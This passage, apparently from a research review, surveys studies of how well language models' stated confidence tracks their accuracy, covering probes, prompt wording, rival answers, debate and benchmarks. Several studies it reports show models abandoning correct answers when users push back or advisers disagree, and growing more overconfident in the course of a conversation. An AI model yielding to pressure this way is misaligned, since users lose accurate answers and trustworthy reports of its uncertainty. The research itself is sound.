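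The stored state contains more information than the answer's probability. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. This conclusion is compatible with both readings, because the model could use such an evaluation to estimate correctness or to decide whether to commit to the answer.

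Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They collected confident wrong answers from two models with 3 billion parameters and replaced each answer in the conversation with the correct one. They kept the cases where this made the model prefer low ratings more strongly, and traced the change to specific connections in the model. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reduced the preference for high ratings over low ones by 74% to 79%.

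Zhao and colleagues conclude from a further check on one of the models that it is "confident in what it said, not in what is true", which seems to support the commitment reading. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect". They replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", and then with "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Over many such questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the model's preference for high ratings by similar amounts.

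But the check used cases chosen because the right answer lowered the model's confidence, and excluded those in which it raised confidence. The check therefore shows that some overconfidence comes from the answer being the model's own, whether or not it is correct, but it can't show how common this is.

Steering the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it reduced the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.570 to 0.020. A gentler setting had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the stronger steering probably weakened discrimination between right and wrong answers. Platt scaling, an ordinary correction that fits a curve to marked answers without changing the model, reached an ECE of 0.008, so the steering is more useful as evidence about what causes miscalibration than as a way to fix it.

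Models might also have learned confidence phrases from text that has nothing to do with the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested this in models with public training data. For each question, they found ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence. They estimated which texts had more influence on the stated number by checking whether training on a text would change the model in the same direction as training on the model's own exchange.

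In OLMo2-13B, the texts about confidence had more influence in about 56% of the comparisons. In two smaller related models, the texts about the question had more influence, in about 59% of the comparisons for OLMo2-7B and 54% for OLMo-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but the evidence comes from only one larger model.

When Xia and colleagues left the stated confidence out of the calculation, the results barely changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the scores mostly reflect the surrounding text rather than the stated confidence. Searching by shared words would also miss relevant texts that are worded differently. It remains plausible that models learn to sound confident without learning when to be confident, but this study is weak evidence for it.

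### From "a probe can read it" to "the model knows it"

Miao and Ungar describe poor stated confidence as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their description assumes that if a probe can predict accuracy from a model's activations, the model knows how likely it is to be right.

Their probe reads the activations before the model answers, so it cannot be evaluating that answer. It may detect only that a question is of a hard kind, not that the model has made a particular mistake. The same may be true of Ghosh and colleagues' probes.

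Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could predict whether an answer was correct from the activations at several positions, including the token after the line break. But steering or replacing the activations at that token had no effect on the model's stated confidence. So a probe's success at one position isn't evidence that the model uses the information there.

There may also be less hidden information than "readout failure" suggests. If Gemma 4 contained much information about its errors that its outputs didn't reveal, a probe should detect errors better than the outputs do. On SimpleQA, Kumaran's probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.66, the same as the answer probability alone. In Gemma 3, the probe was only slightly better, at 0.64 against 0.62. In these models, most of the information the probe could find was already in the output probabilities, although the stated confidence reflected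 little of it.

Miao and Ungar also found that directions for stated confidence taken from base models worked in the post-trained versions. In the most extreme case, steering reduced the average confidence of Llama 3.1 8B from 88% to 11%. They suggest that post-training leaves the confidence signal in place and impairs only how the model expresses it. But the surviving direction is for stated confidence, so this result doesn't show that the information about accuracy survived too.

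A change in behaviour would be better evidence of knowledge. If steering a model along a direction that tracks correctness made it withhold specifically its wrong answers, the model would have to be using information about correctness. Kumaran's steering along the direction for answer probability comes closest, because it changed how often Gemma 4 abstained, but a change in the overall rate does not establish that the model kept its right answers and withheld its wrong ones.

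### How far the results extend to larger models

The evidence from activations comes from open models with at most 31 billion parameters, and most of it from models with 3 to 13 billion. Zhao and colleagues found similar sets of components in a model with 7 billion parameters and its relative with 3 billion, but that difference in size is small compared with the gap to a leading commercial model. A larger model might have more information about its own errors or use it better.

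The gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness has wider support, because Kumaran also found it in GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash preview. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, but the two-stage test needs only text output, unlike probing or steering, so anyone with access to a newer model can repeat it.

Training may matter as much as size. Kumaran suggests that current training methods may reward models for sounding suitably cautious and for abstaining, without tying the signals behind this behaviour to the truth. The experiments did not test that explanation. Researchers could test it by running the two-stage test before and after training with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues, which scores each stated confidence against whether the answer was correct. If ordinary post-training causes the gap, the gap should shrink after this training.

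## How the way of asking, earlier answers and feedback change confidence

A model's confidence in an answer can change a great deal during a conversation, even though its weights stay the same. Its confidence depends on how someone words the question, whose answer the text appears to be, and what anyone says about the answer afterwards. As with witnesses, changing confidence equally for every answer would damage only calibration, but raising it more for wrong answers would also damage the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

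### Wording and format

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how the text before an answer affects the probability a model gives it. Five open chat models each answered short questions from all four datasets. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang kept each guess, its stated confidence and its mark for correctness fixed, and calculated the guess's answer probability in different contexts, including the original prompt and a bare version with only the question and the word "Answer:".

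| Confidence signal for the same answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Answer probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |

A researcher will conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better than answer probability does if they use the bare question, but the opposite if they use the original prompt. The expected calibration error (ECE) of answer probability is almost the same with both prompts, but the errors are mostly in opposite directions. The average answer probability was 15% after the bare question, which was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations, and 73% after the original prompt, which was too high in all 20.

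A likely reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right. Kim and Kang's results with intermediate prompts fit this explanation. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, alone raised the AUROC from 0.55 to about 0.72. They recommend measuring the signal and setting any cut-off with the same prompt that will be used in practice. A rule that sends answers below 50% to a human reviewer would flag most answers under one of these prompts and far fewer under the other.

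Stated confidence also varies with the wording of the prompt. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, asked nine models in seven different ways how confident they were. Some prompts changed the scale, some replaced "confidence" with "certainty" or "probability", and others asked for a phrase such as "Almost certain". In one example, GPT-4o's confidence in a single answer about a children's television series ranged from 5% to 95%.

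A signal that never changes is not necessarily better. Xia and colleagues simulated one that measures how hard each question is, regardless of the answer. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. A real model's stated confidence can behave in nearly the same way. When they asked a Mistral model for the genre of the television series *Amen*, a situation comedy, its stated confidence was 85% to 95% for every answer they checked, including "drama" and "reggae".

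Kim and Kang found the same weakness on a larger scale by writing different answers into the model's reply and letting it fill in only the probability. The dataset's right answer got 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a wrong answer from another model. It got more in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, this equals an AUROC of 0.55 for answers to the same question. Much of the AUROC of 0.70 in the table may therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones. Spelling made a larger difference, as the standard form of a right answer to a trivia question got 11.4 points more than another accepted form.

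### Suggestion and rival answers

A researcher who asks a model how likely an answer is to be right has to put the answer in the prompt, which can make the answer seem more plausible to the model. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model with no information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% probability to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

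They expected this to happen mostly on questions about which a model has learned little. To test the idea, they had Qwen3-8B answer 1,000 trivia questions, generated ten candidate answers to each, and measured P(True) for every candidate separately. If the model's confidence fell when it lacked the answer, the ten values should add up to about 1 when its answer was right and less when it was wrong. If its errors were firm misconceptions, the totals should be similar in both cases. The average total was higher for questions it got wrong, as suggestibility predicts. Some wrong answers had totals near 0, so the model was not equally suggestible on every question.

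Their correction divides the confidence in an answer by the total for that answer and its rivals. If *f* is the model's confidence in a claim, *a* is its answer and *r* stands for each rival,

$$\text{corrected confidence} = \frac{f(a)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(a) + \sum_{r} w_r\, f(r)\bigr)} .$$

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and is low for a rival that repeats another rival or could be true alongside the answer. The method assumes that suggestion inflates confidence in all the rivals by the same factor.

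Suppose that two answers to different questions each get 90% confidence. If the rivals of the first get 10% in total, its confidence stays at 90%. If three rivals of the second get 80%, 70% and 60%, the total is 300%, and dividing by it lowers the second answer's confidence to 30%. A model that is highly confident in each of several competing answers gives little reason to believe any one of them. Because the correction depends on the rivals, it can change the ranking of answers, whereas rescaling all confidence values by one rule cannot.

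The model has to rate each candidate in a separate request. If it rates them all in one reply, it can make the numbers add up to 100% by arithmetic, which hides the problem.

The full method, DINCO, averages the corrected confidence with sampling agreement. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared it with agreement among ten samples, which took about the same number of requests.

| Model and questions | Signal | ECE | AUROC |
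|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | P(True), corrected for rivals | 0.171 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Sampling agreement | 0.236 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | P(True), corrected for rivals | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Sampling agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 |
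| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 |

Taking 100 samples from Qwen3-8B instead of ten hardly improved agreement, so DINCO's advantage comes from the ratings of rival answers and not just from extra computation.

These figures depend on access to token probabilities. When the researchers used only GPT-4.1's text output, with stated percentages in place of P(True), DINCO's AUROC fell to 0.605, well below the 0.750 for plain agreement, although DINCO was still better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with 0.697 against 0.748. With only the text available, agreement was therefore better for finding errors in both models. The correction has no effect when a model is sure of one wrong answer and rejects all the others, because its confidence across the answers then adds up to no more than 100%.

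### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, they placed each of the four options either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the option was to be right. Six open chat models gave an option more confidence when it appeared in their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages, and 26.8 for phrases from "very low" to "very high".

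The size of the effect varied widely. With stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. For GPT-5.2, it was 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points with the three methods. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the effect averaged between 8 and 11 points for the six open models.

The researchers wrote all four options into the model's turn, including wrong ones it might never have chosen. The effect therefore comes from the answer's position in the conversation and does not require the model to recognise its own work. Some of it may come from wording, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Kim and Kang kept the position constant by putting every answer in the model's turn, and a model's own wrong answer then got only 4.4 points more than another model's wrong answer to the same question.

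This is the opposite of flattery, which would lead a model to give the user's answers more confidence than its own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is less clear whether ownership makes errors harder to find. Their plot of individual answers shows a cluster of wrong options that got close to 0% confidence when presented as the user's answers and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. An increase that large could easily make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But right answers may have risen less partly because their confidence was already high.

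Their remedy is to move the answer into the user's message before asking for confidence, which anyone can do by pasting it into a new conversation. On average, this reduced ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. Some overconfidence remained, since average confidence in the four options should add up to 100% but added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. The totals were between 198% and 315% when the options were in the model's own turn.

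### Seeing an earlier answer

Seeing its own earlier answer also affects whether a model changes that answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in their experiment on city latitudes by either showing or hiding the model's first answer when it answered again. The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each condition. Kumaran and colleagues later published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

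When the model received no advice and its first answer was hidden, its confidence in that answer was almost exactly right on average. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high, and it never changed its answer. The visible answer contained no new evidence, because the model had produced it from the same question with the same weights.

Gemma was not simply copying its earlier answer without considering the question again. To test for this, the researchers gave it a task it could do perfectly, identifying which of two numbers was even, and replaced its right answers with wrong ones. It changed 74.5% of the planted answers but only 8.8% of its real ones. Still, across the different kinds of advice, it kept about a quarter of the planted answers, although they were obviously wrong.

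When the prompt credited the earlier answer to another language model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed its mind about 31% of the time with the answer hidden and 33% with it visible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' remedy also counters the bias by presenting the answer as someone else's.

### Advice and disagreement

In most conditions, the second prompt also contained advice from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. No such model existed, so the researchers could choose what it advised. They compared Gemma's new confidence with the figure that Bayes' rule gives. If the adviser has accuracy *a* and disagrees,

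$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-a}{a} .$$

Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The new odds are 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, so the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63%.

The table shows how many percentage points Gemma's confidence in its first choice was above or below the Bayesian figure.

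| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

When the first answer was hidden, disagreement changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreement changed it 1.1 times as much. In the example, a fall 2.58 times as large would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would switch to the other answer.

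Even advice no better than guessing had this effect. The prompt included a note that 50% accuracy was chance on a two-option question. Yet when an adviser with that accuracy disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%.

When the model could see its first answer, it trusted that answer too much but also gave too much weight to disagreement, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Hiding the answer removes only the first error, so a user who hides it before passing on a second opinion may make the model's confidence less accurate.

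Many of the answers that lost confidence were right. Gemma got roughly three-quarters of these questions right at first, and the researchers had the adviser disagree whether or not Gemma was right. When Gemma could not see its first answers, it changed 85% of them. Even if it changed every wrong answer, it must also have changed about 80% of the right ones. Some of these changes were reasonable, since the prompt described many of the advisers as highly accurate.

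GPT-4o also gave disagreement too much weight. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, so the pattern is not universal.

### Persuasion over several turns

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models a question and then sent replies meant to change their answers. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer, adjusted for length. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.064 for the first answer to 0.264 for the second. The ECE of the model's stated confidence also rose, from 0.220 to 0.417. On average, 23.7% of the conversations in which Llama's confidence rose ended with a wrong answer in place of a right one.

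This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that criticism made a model less confident, because the two studies measured confidence in different answers. Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the first choice, whether or not the model kept it, while Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave next. When a user objects to "Jefferson", for example, the model can lose confidence in it, switch to "Adams", and then give "Adams" a high probability. Some of the increase in ECE also comes from lower accuracy, because a model that stays equally confident while making more errors becomes more overconfident.

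*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, over several rounds of persuasion. Confidence fell gradually before a model changed its answer, and answers that started with lower confidence were more likely to change. Low initial confidence therefore suggests that a model may change its answer under pressure, whether or not that answer is right.

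Zhang and colleagues address this with a probe that estimates confidence from the model's activations at each turn. They train it to predict the accuracy of answers that had similar confidence at the same point in a conversation. For Llama on trivia, the probe reduced the second-turn ECE from 0.264 to 0.023. The Brier score for the whole conversation, which also reflects discrimination, improved much less, from 0.222 to 0.200. Ordinary users can't apply the probe because it requires answers marked for correctness and access to the model's activations.

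A model should still change its confidence in response to good evidence. If it is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser with 90% accuracy disagrees, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 31%, and it should switch. Its confidence before feedback may not show which answers the feedback will improve. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that a model's initial answer probability was a good guide to whether its first answer was right, but a poor guide to how much its accuracy improved after several rounds of feedback.

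### Debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue assigned sides of six policy questions. After each of three speeches, the models privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so confidence should average 50% across the two sides. This let the researchers measure overconfidence without deciding who had argued better.

In 60 debates between different models, average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, even though the models had heard the other side's arguments. When models debated copies of themselves, it rose from 64.1% to 75.2%.

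In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more. Two debaters with different information can both have good reason to expect a win, and each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far when they call this result logically impossible. Over many debates, however, such differences should average out and leave average confidence near 50%, far below the observed 83%.

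The rise in confidence may not occur with factual questions, because the models were rating their chance of winning, not whether their arguments were true. The averages also can't be used to tell whether eventual winners were more confident than losers. If confidence rose equally on both sides, it could have become less calibrated without becoming a worse predictor of the winner.

Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% helped only partly, because their average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. OpenAI's o3-mini opened with 50% every time, which is perfectly calibrated on average but gives no information about who will win.

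### Feedback on earlier judgements

The memory experiment by Ranjan and colleagues comes closest to testing feedback directly. Six models had to identify which words they had copied and which they had made up, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the runs, the next prompt included feedback on whether their last judgement had been right.

Confidence was 0.06 points higher for right judgements than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. This reversal was a change of only 0.12 points on a scale that spans five points. The experiment had 72,000 judgements, enough to make even a tiny difference statistically significant. Confidence was almost useless for finding errors in either condition.

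The AUROC of 0.34 for Llama 3.3 with feedback is less serious than it looks, because it combines words the researchers supplied with words the model made up. For the supplied words, Llama's confidence tracked its accuracy better with feedback than without it. The low overall figure reflects differences in confidence between the two kinds of words. If a model is more confident about the kind it judges less accurately, its overall AUROC can fall below 0.5 even if its confidence is informative within each kind.

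Feedback also changed how well the models did the task. Accuracy rose from 38% to 57% for words the models had made up and fell from 76% to 57% for supplied words. The models also made more mistakes when copying words. These changes make it hard to isolate any effect of feedback on confidence. The task, remembering where a word came from, is also quite different from answering a factual question.

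### Comparison with witnesses

When an officer confirms a witness's choice, the witness becomes more confident, especially if the choice was wrong. By contrast, Ranjan and colleagues' feedback was truthful, concerned the previous judgement while the next rating concerned a new one, and slightly lowered confidence overall. Agreement from an adviser is more like the officer's remark, but it raised Gemma's confidence only slightly more than it should have. A direct test would be to praise a model's answers whether or not they were right, then compare the change in confidence for right and wrong answers.

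The third prediction was that approval, repetition or ownership would raise confidence without raising accuracy, and would do so more for wrong answers. Ownership and seeing an earlier answer did raise confidence without raising accuracy, often by 15 points or more. The evidence that confidence rises more for wrong answers is much weaker, because these studies mostly report average confidence or ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' cluster of wrong answers supports it, as do the higher totals that Wang and Stengel-Eskin found on questions the model got wrong. Neither result shows how far ownership reduces AUROC.

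Models differ most from witnesses in how they respond to criticism, because it can lower their confidence in right answers. Even if confidence in wrong answers falls just as much, this can make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 70% to every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. If a user objects to every answer and each loses 40 points, the order stays the same. But if the user objects to a random half, the right answers are split between 90% and 50%, and the wrong ones between 70% and 30%. A right answer at 50% now ranks below a wrong one at 70%, and the AUROC drops to 0.75.

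If a user objects mainly to wrong answers, the model's loss of confidence after an objection can make errors easier to find. How well low confidence signals an error after a challenge therefore depends partly on how much the user knows, which the model usually cannot reliably judge. A confidence estimate saved before the challenge avoids this problem.

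## How well low confidence identifies wrong answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them wrong. A user marks the 150 low-confidence answers, and 90 of them are wrong. That is 60% of the marked answers, compared with 13% of the rest, so the marked answers are worth checking. But the 850 unmarked answers still contain 110 errors, more than half of the total.

A user needs two quantities to judge such a warning. The error rate among marked answers, here 90/150 or 60%, shows how seriously to take a mark. The share of all errors that are marked, here 90/200 or 45%, shows how many errors the user will catch by checking only the marked answers. Marking 150 answers at random would give about 20% for the first and 15% for the second. Moving the cut-off usually improves one quantity and worsens the other. If the user moved it so that 400 answers were marked and 150 of them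 were wrong, the share of errors marked would rise to 75%, but the error rate among marked answers would fall to 38%.

The error rate among marked answers also depends on how often the model is wrong overall. Suppose a better model makes only 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and low confidence still marks 45% of wrong answers and 7.5% of right ones. That gives about 22 marked errors and 71 marked right answers, so about three-quarters of the marked answers are right. A marked answer is still about eight times as likely to be wrong as an unmarked one. The prediction taken from witness research, that low confidence warns of error even under poor conditions, requires only that marked answers be wrong more often than unmarked ones, even if low confidence misses most errors.

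In most tests, the model answers each question in a new conversation, with no feedback or pressure, so the results show how well low confidence identifies wrong answers under fairly good conditions.

### Confidence and difficulty

In a study published in May 2026, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but answers with higher confidence were right much more often than answers with lower confidence.

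The nine-point gap hides large differences between easy and hard questions. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, OpenAI's o3 got 97.7% right with an average confidence of 75.6%. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the law school exam, GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

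Reading questions and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty and little else. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death, then states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US government life tables.

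With a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the chance of success was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the chance of success was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points, while the chance of success rose by 82. When confidence changes only about half as much as accuracy, it will tend to be too high on the hardest questions and too low on the easiest ones, even without any motive for sounding sure.

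Low confidence is still a useful warning here, because confidence is lower on the harder questions. But even the low scores are too high. A reader who sees 34% will expect the answer to be right about one time in three, when the real chance was about one in ten.

Models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell on harder questions. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions got harder. On their scale, 0 means roughly that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and 1 that it does not fall at all. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying hard questions.

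Some models had probably memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in fewer than 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Memorisation can't explain the whole difference in scores, because these two Claude models still scored 0.18 and 0.33, far below the chat models' average.

LifeEval is also an unusually easy test of whether a model can recognise difficulty, because the question itself gives the margin of error, which most questions don't. In HaluEval, another of the six sets, models rated answers that the researchers had supplied, with a short passage to check them against. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 95.7%, although only 52% of the answers were right. Even if it gave every right answer 100%, its confidence in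 the false ones must have averaged at least 91%.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* also found that accuracy falls faster than confidence. On yes-or-no reasoning questions, a 10-point drop in stated confidence corresponded to a drop in accuracy of about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1, but only about five points for people answering the same kind of question. When the three most accurate models stated 100% confidence, they were right 80% to 86% of the time. By these figures, an answer from GPT-4o or o1 at 90% confidence would be right only about 55% to 61% of the time, not much better than guessing.

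For such a model, 90% is low confidence, and a user who only doubts answers below 50% will miss the warning. Participants in the same study had trouble with this. When they saw an answer that a model gave with 80% to 90% confidence, they became more overconfident but no more accurate, even if they could see the model's confidence. A useful cut-off has to be based on the model's record on similar questions.

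### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions for their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, and kept them private so that models could not train on them. A quarter of the questions require spatial reasoning, and a quarter require precise calculation. Another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest are "unknowable" without direct access to the facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered every question three times, and the results appeared in July 2026.

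The table gives results for five of the models and one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column shows the Brier score each would get by reporting their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, which would give no warning of which answers were wrong.

| | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
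| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875.

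Claude and Gemini, the two best models, had the same Brier score, but Gemini's owed more to its higher accuracy. Compared with reporting the same confidence for every answer, Claude's reported confidence improved the score by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040. For another Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported confidence taken at face value was no better than a constant. It might still rank that model's answers usefully, since poor calibration can worsen a Brier score enough to hide good discrimination.

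Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a clear exception to the prediction that low confidence warns of error. Most of its confidence values were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, but its accuracy had little relation to its confidence.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually reported 25% confidence, the value that the prompt gave for a random guess, but they were right much more often than that. The answer options may have helped them guess, since some colours are more likely than others for a kiosk. Low confidence overstated the risk of error here, whereas in LifeEval low confidence understated it.

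The mix of questions probably helped the best models. A model can give low confidence to a question about a kiosk just by recognising that nobody could know the answer. Nearly all the models did well on the calculations, so recognising the type of question would separate many right answers from wrong ones. Mistakes are harder to find among questions that all look answerable.

### Models that hardly ever report low confidence

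When a model reports confidence close to 100% for nearly every answer, users have few low reports to act on. Researchers call this saturation. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the reports were 95% or higher.

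Two of the models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never gave a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. For the other five, 95% to 99% of the wrong answers had a confidence of at least 50%. Flagging answers below 50% would therefore have caught at most about one error in 20.

The AUROC for the seven models still ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, because the few lower reports went to wrong answers more often than to right ones. A rare low report can be a strong warning even when the AUROC is low. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a model reports less than its usual 95% confidence for 40 of the wrong answers and 12 of the right ones. The AUROC is only 0.54, but 77% of the answers with lower confidence are wrong. Saturation mainly reduces the share of errors that low confidence identifies, which is 10% in this example.

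Recalibration can't fix saturation, but a different prompt may help. Cacioli used one short request for a number and always took the model's most probable output. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used a different prompt and found that Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774 on trivia. None of Cacioli's seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded 0.683. The studies used different samples of questions, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

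Cacioli asked the seven models to state their confidence with one of ten phrases instead of a number. Accuracy fell below 5% in five of them, perhaps because the prompt asked them to rate "the answer above" without clearly telling them to answer first.

Training can also produce usable reports of low confidence. After Cacioli's second attempt at training Gemma 3 4B, the model gave about half of its answers 5% confidence and the other half 95%. Of the answers at 5%, 78% were wrong, and these errors made up 77% of all errors in the two groups. Both figures are far better than in the opening example, but the user would have to check about half of the answers, and the training made the model less accurate.

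### Which signal gives the best warning

Other signals may catch errors that stated confidence misses, but a fair comparison needs the same questions and the same model. Gabriel and Wang compared several signals on 2,000 factual questions for each of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was a form of answer probability that looks only at the first meaningful token of the answer, where a model often settles on a particular name or date. It measures how concentrated the probability is among the 100 likeliest tokens at that point:

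$$\text{first-token confidence} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100},$$

where *H* is the entropy of those probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. If one token has all the probability, the score is 1. If two tokens share it equally, the score is about 0.85.

The average AUROC was 0.820 for first-token confidence, 0.793 for agreement in meaning among sampled answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. First-token confidence had a statistically clear lead over agreement in only three of six combinations of model and dataset, so the two are about equally good here. However, agreement needed eleven answers per question, while first-token confidence needed one. Stated confidence was usually worse than both, but it narrowly beat them for Qwen2.5-7B on trivia.

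Low confidence is a considerably better warning at some of these AUROCs than at others. Suppose that confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, that 20% of answers are wrong, and that a user marks the 15% of answers with the lowest confidence. At an AUROC of 0.82, 59% of the marked answers are wrong and the user catches 45% of all errors, almost exactly as in the opening example. At 0.70, these figures fall to 42% and 31%. Even at 0.95, 86% of the marked answers are wrong, but the user catches only 65% of the errors.

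Stated confidence does better in reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement, and the plain average of the two in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table shows the AUROC for each signal.

| Signal | Responses per question | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
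| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Sampling agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Sampling agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both signals | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Agreement among eight responses identified wrong answers better than a single stated confidence did, but slightly worse than the average of eight stated confidences. Combining agreement and stated confidence with just two responses worked better than either signal alone with eight. This suggests that the two signals miss different errors, so a user who can generate a second response would do better to use both.

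Some results differ from the averages. On law questions, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.574, compared with 0.668 for agreement among eight responses. Agreement was also the better signal on problems from a mathematics competition, though there were only 60 of them.

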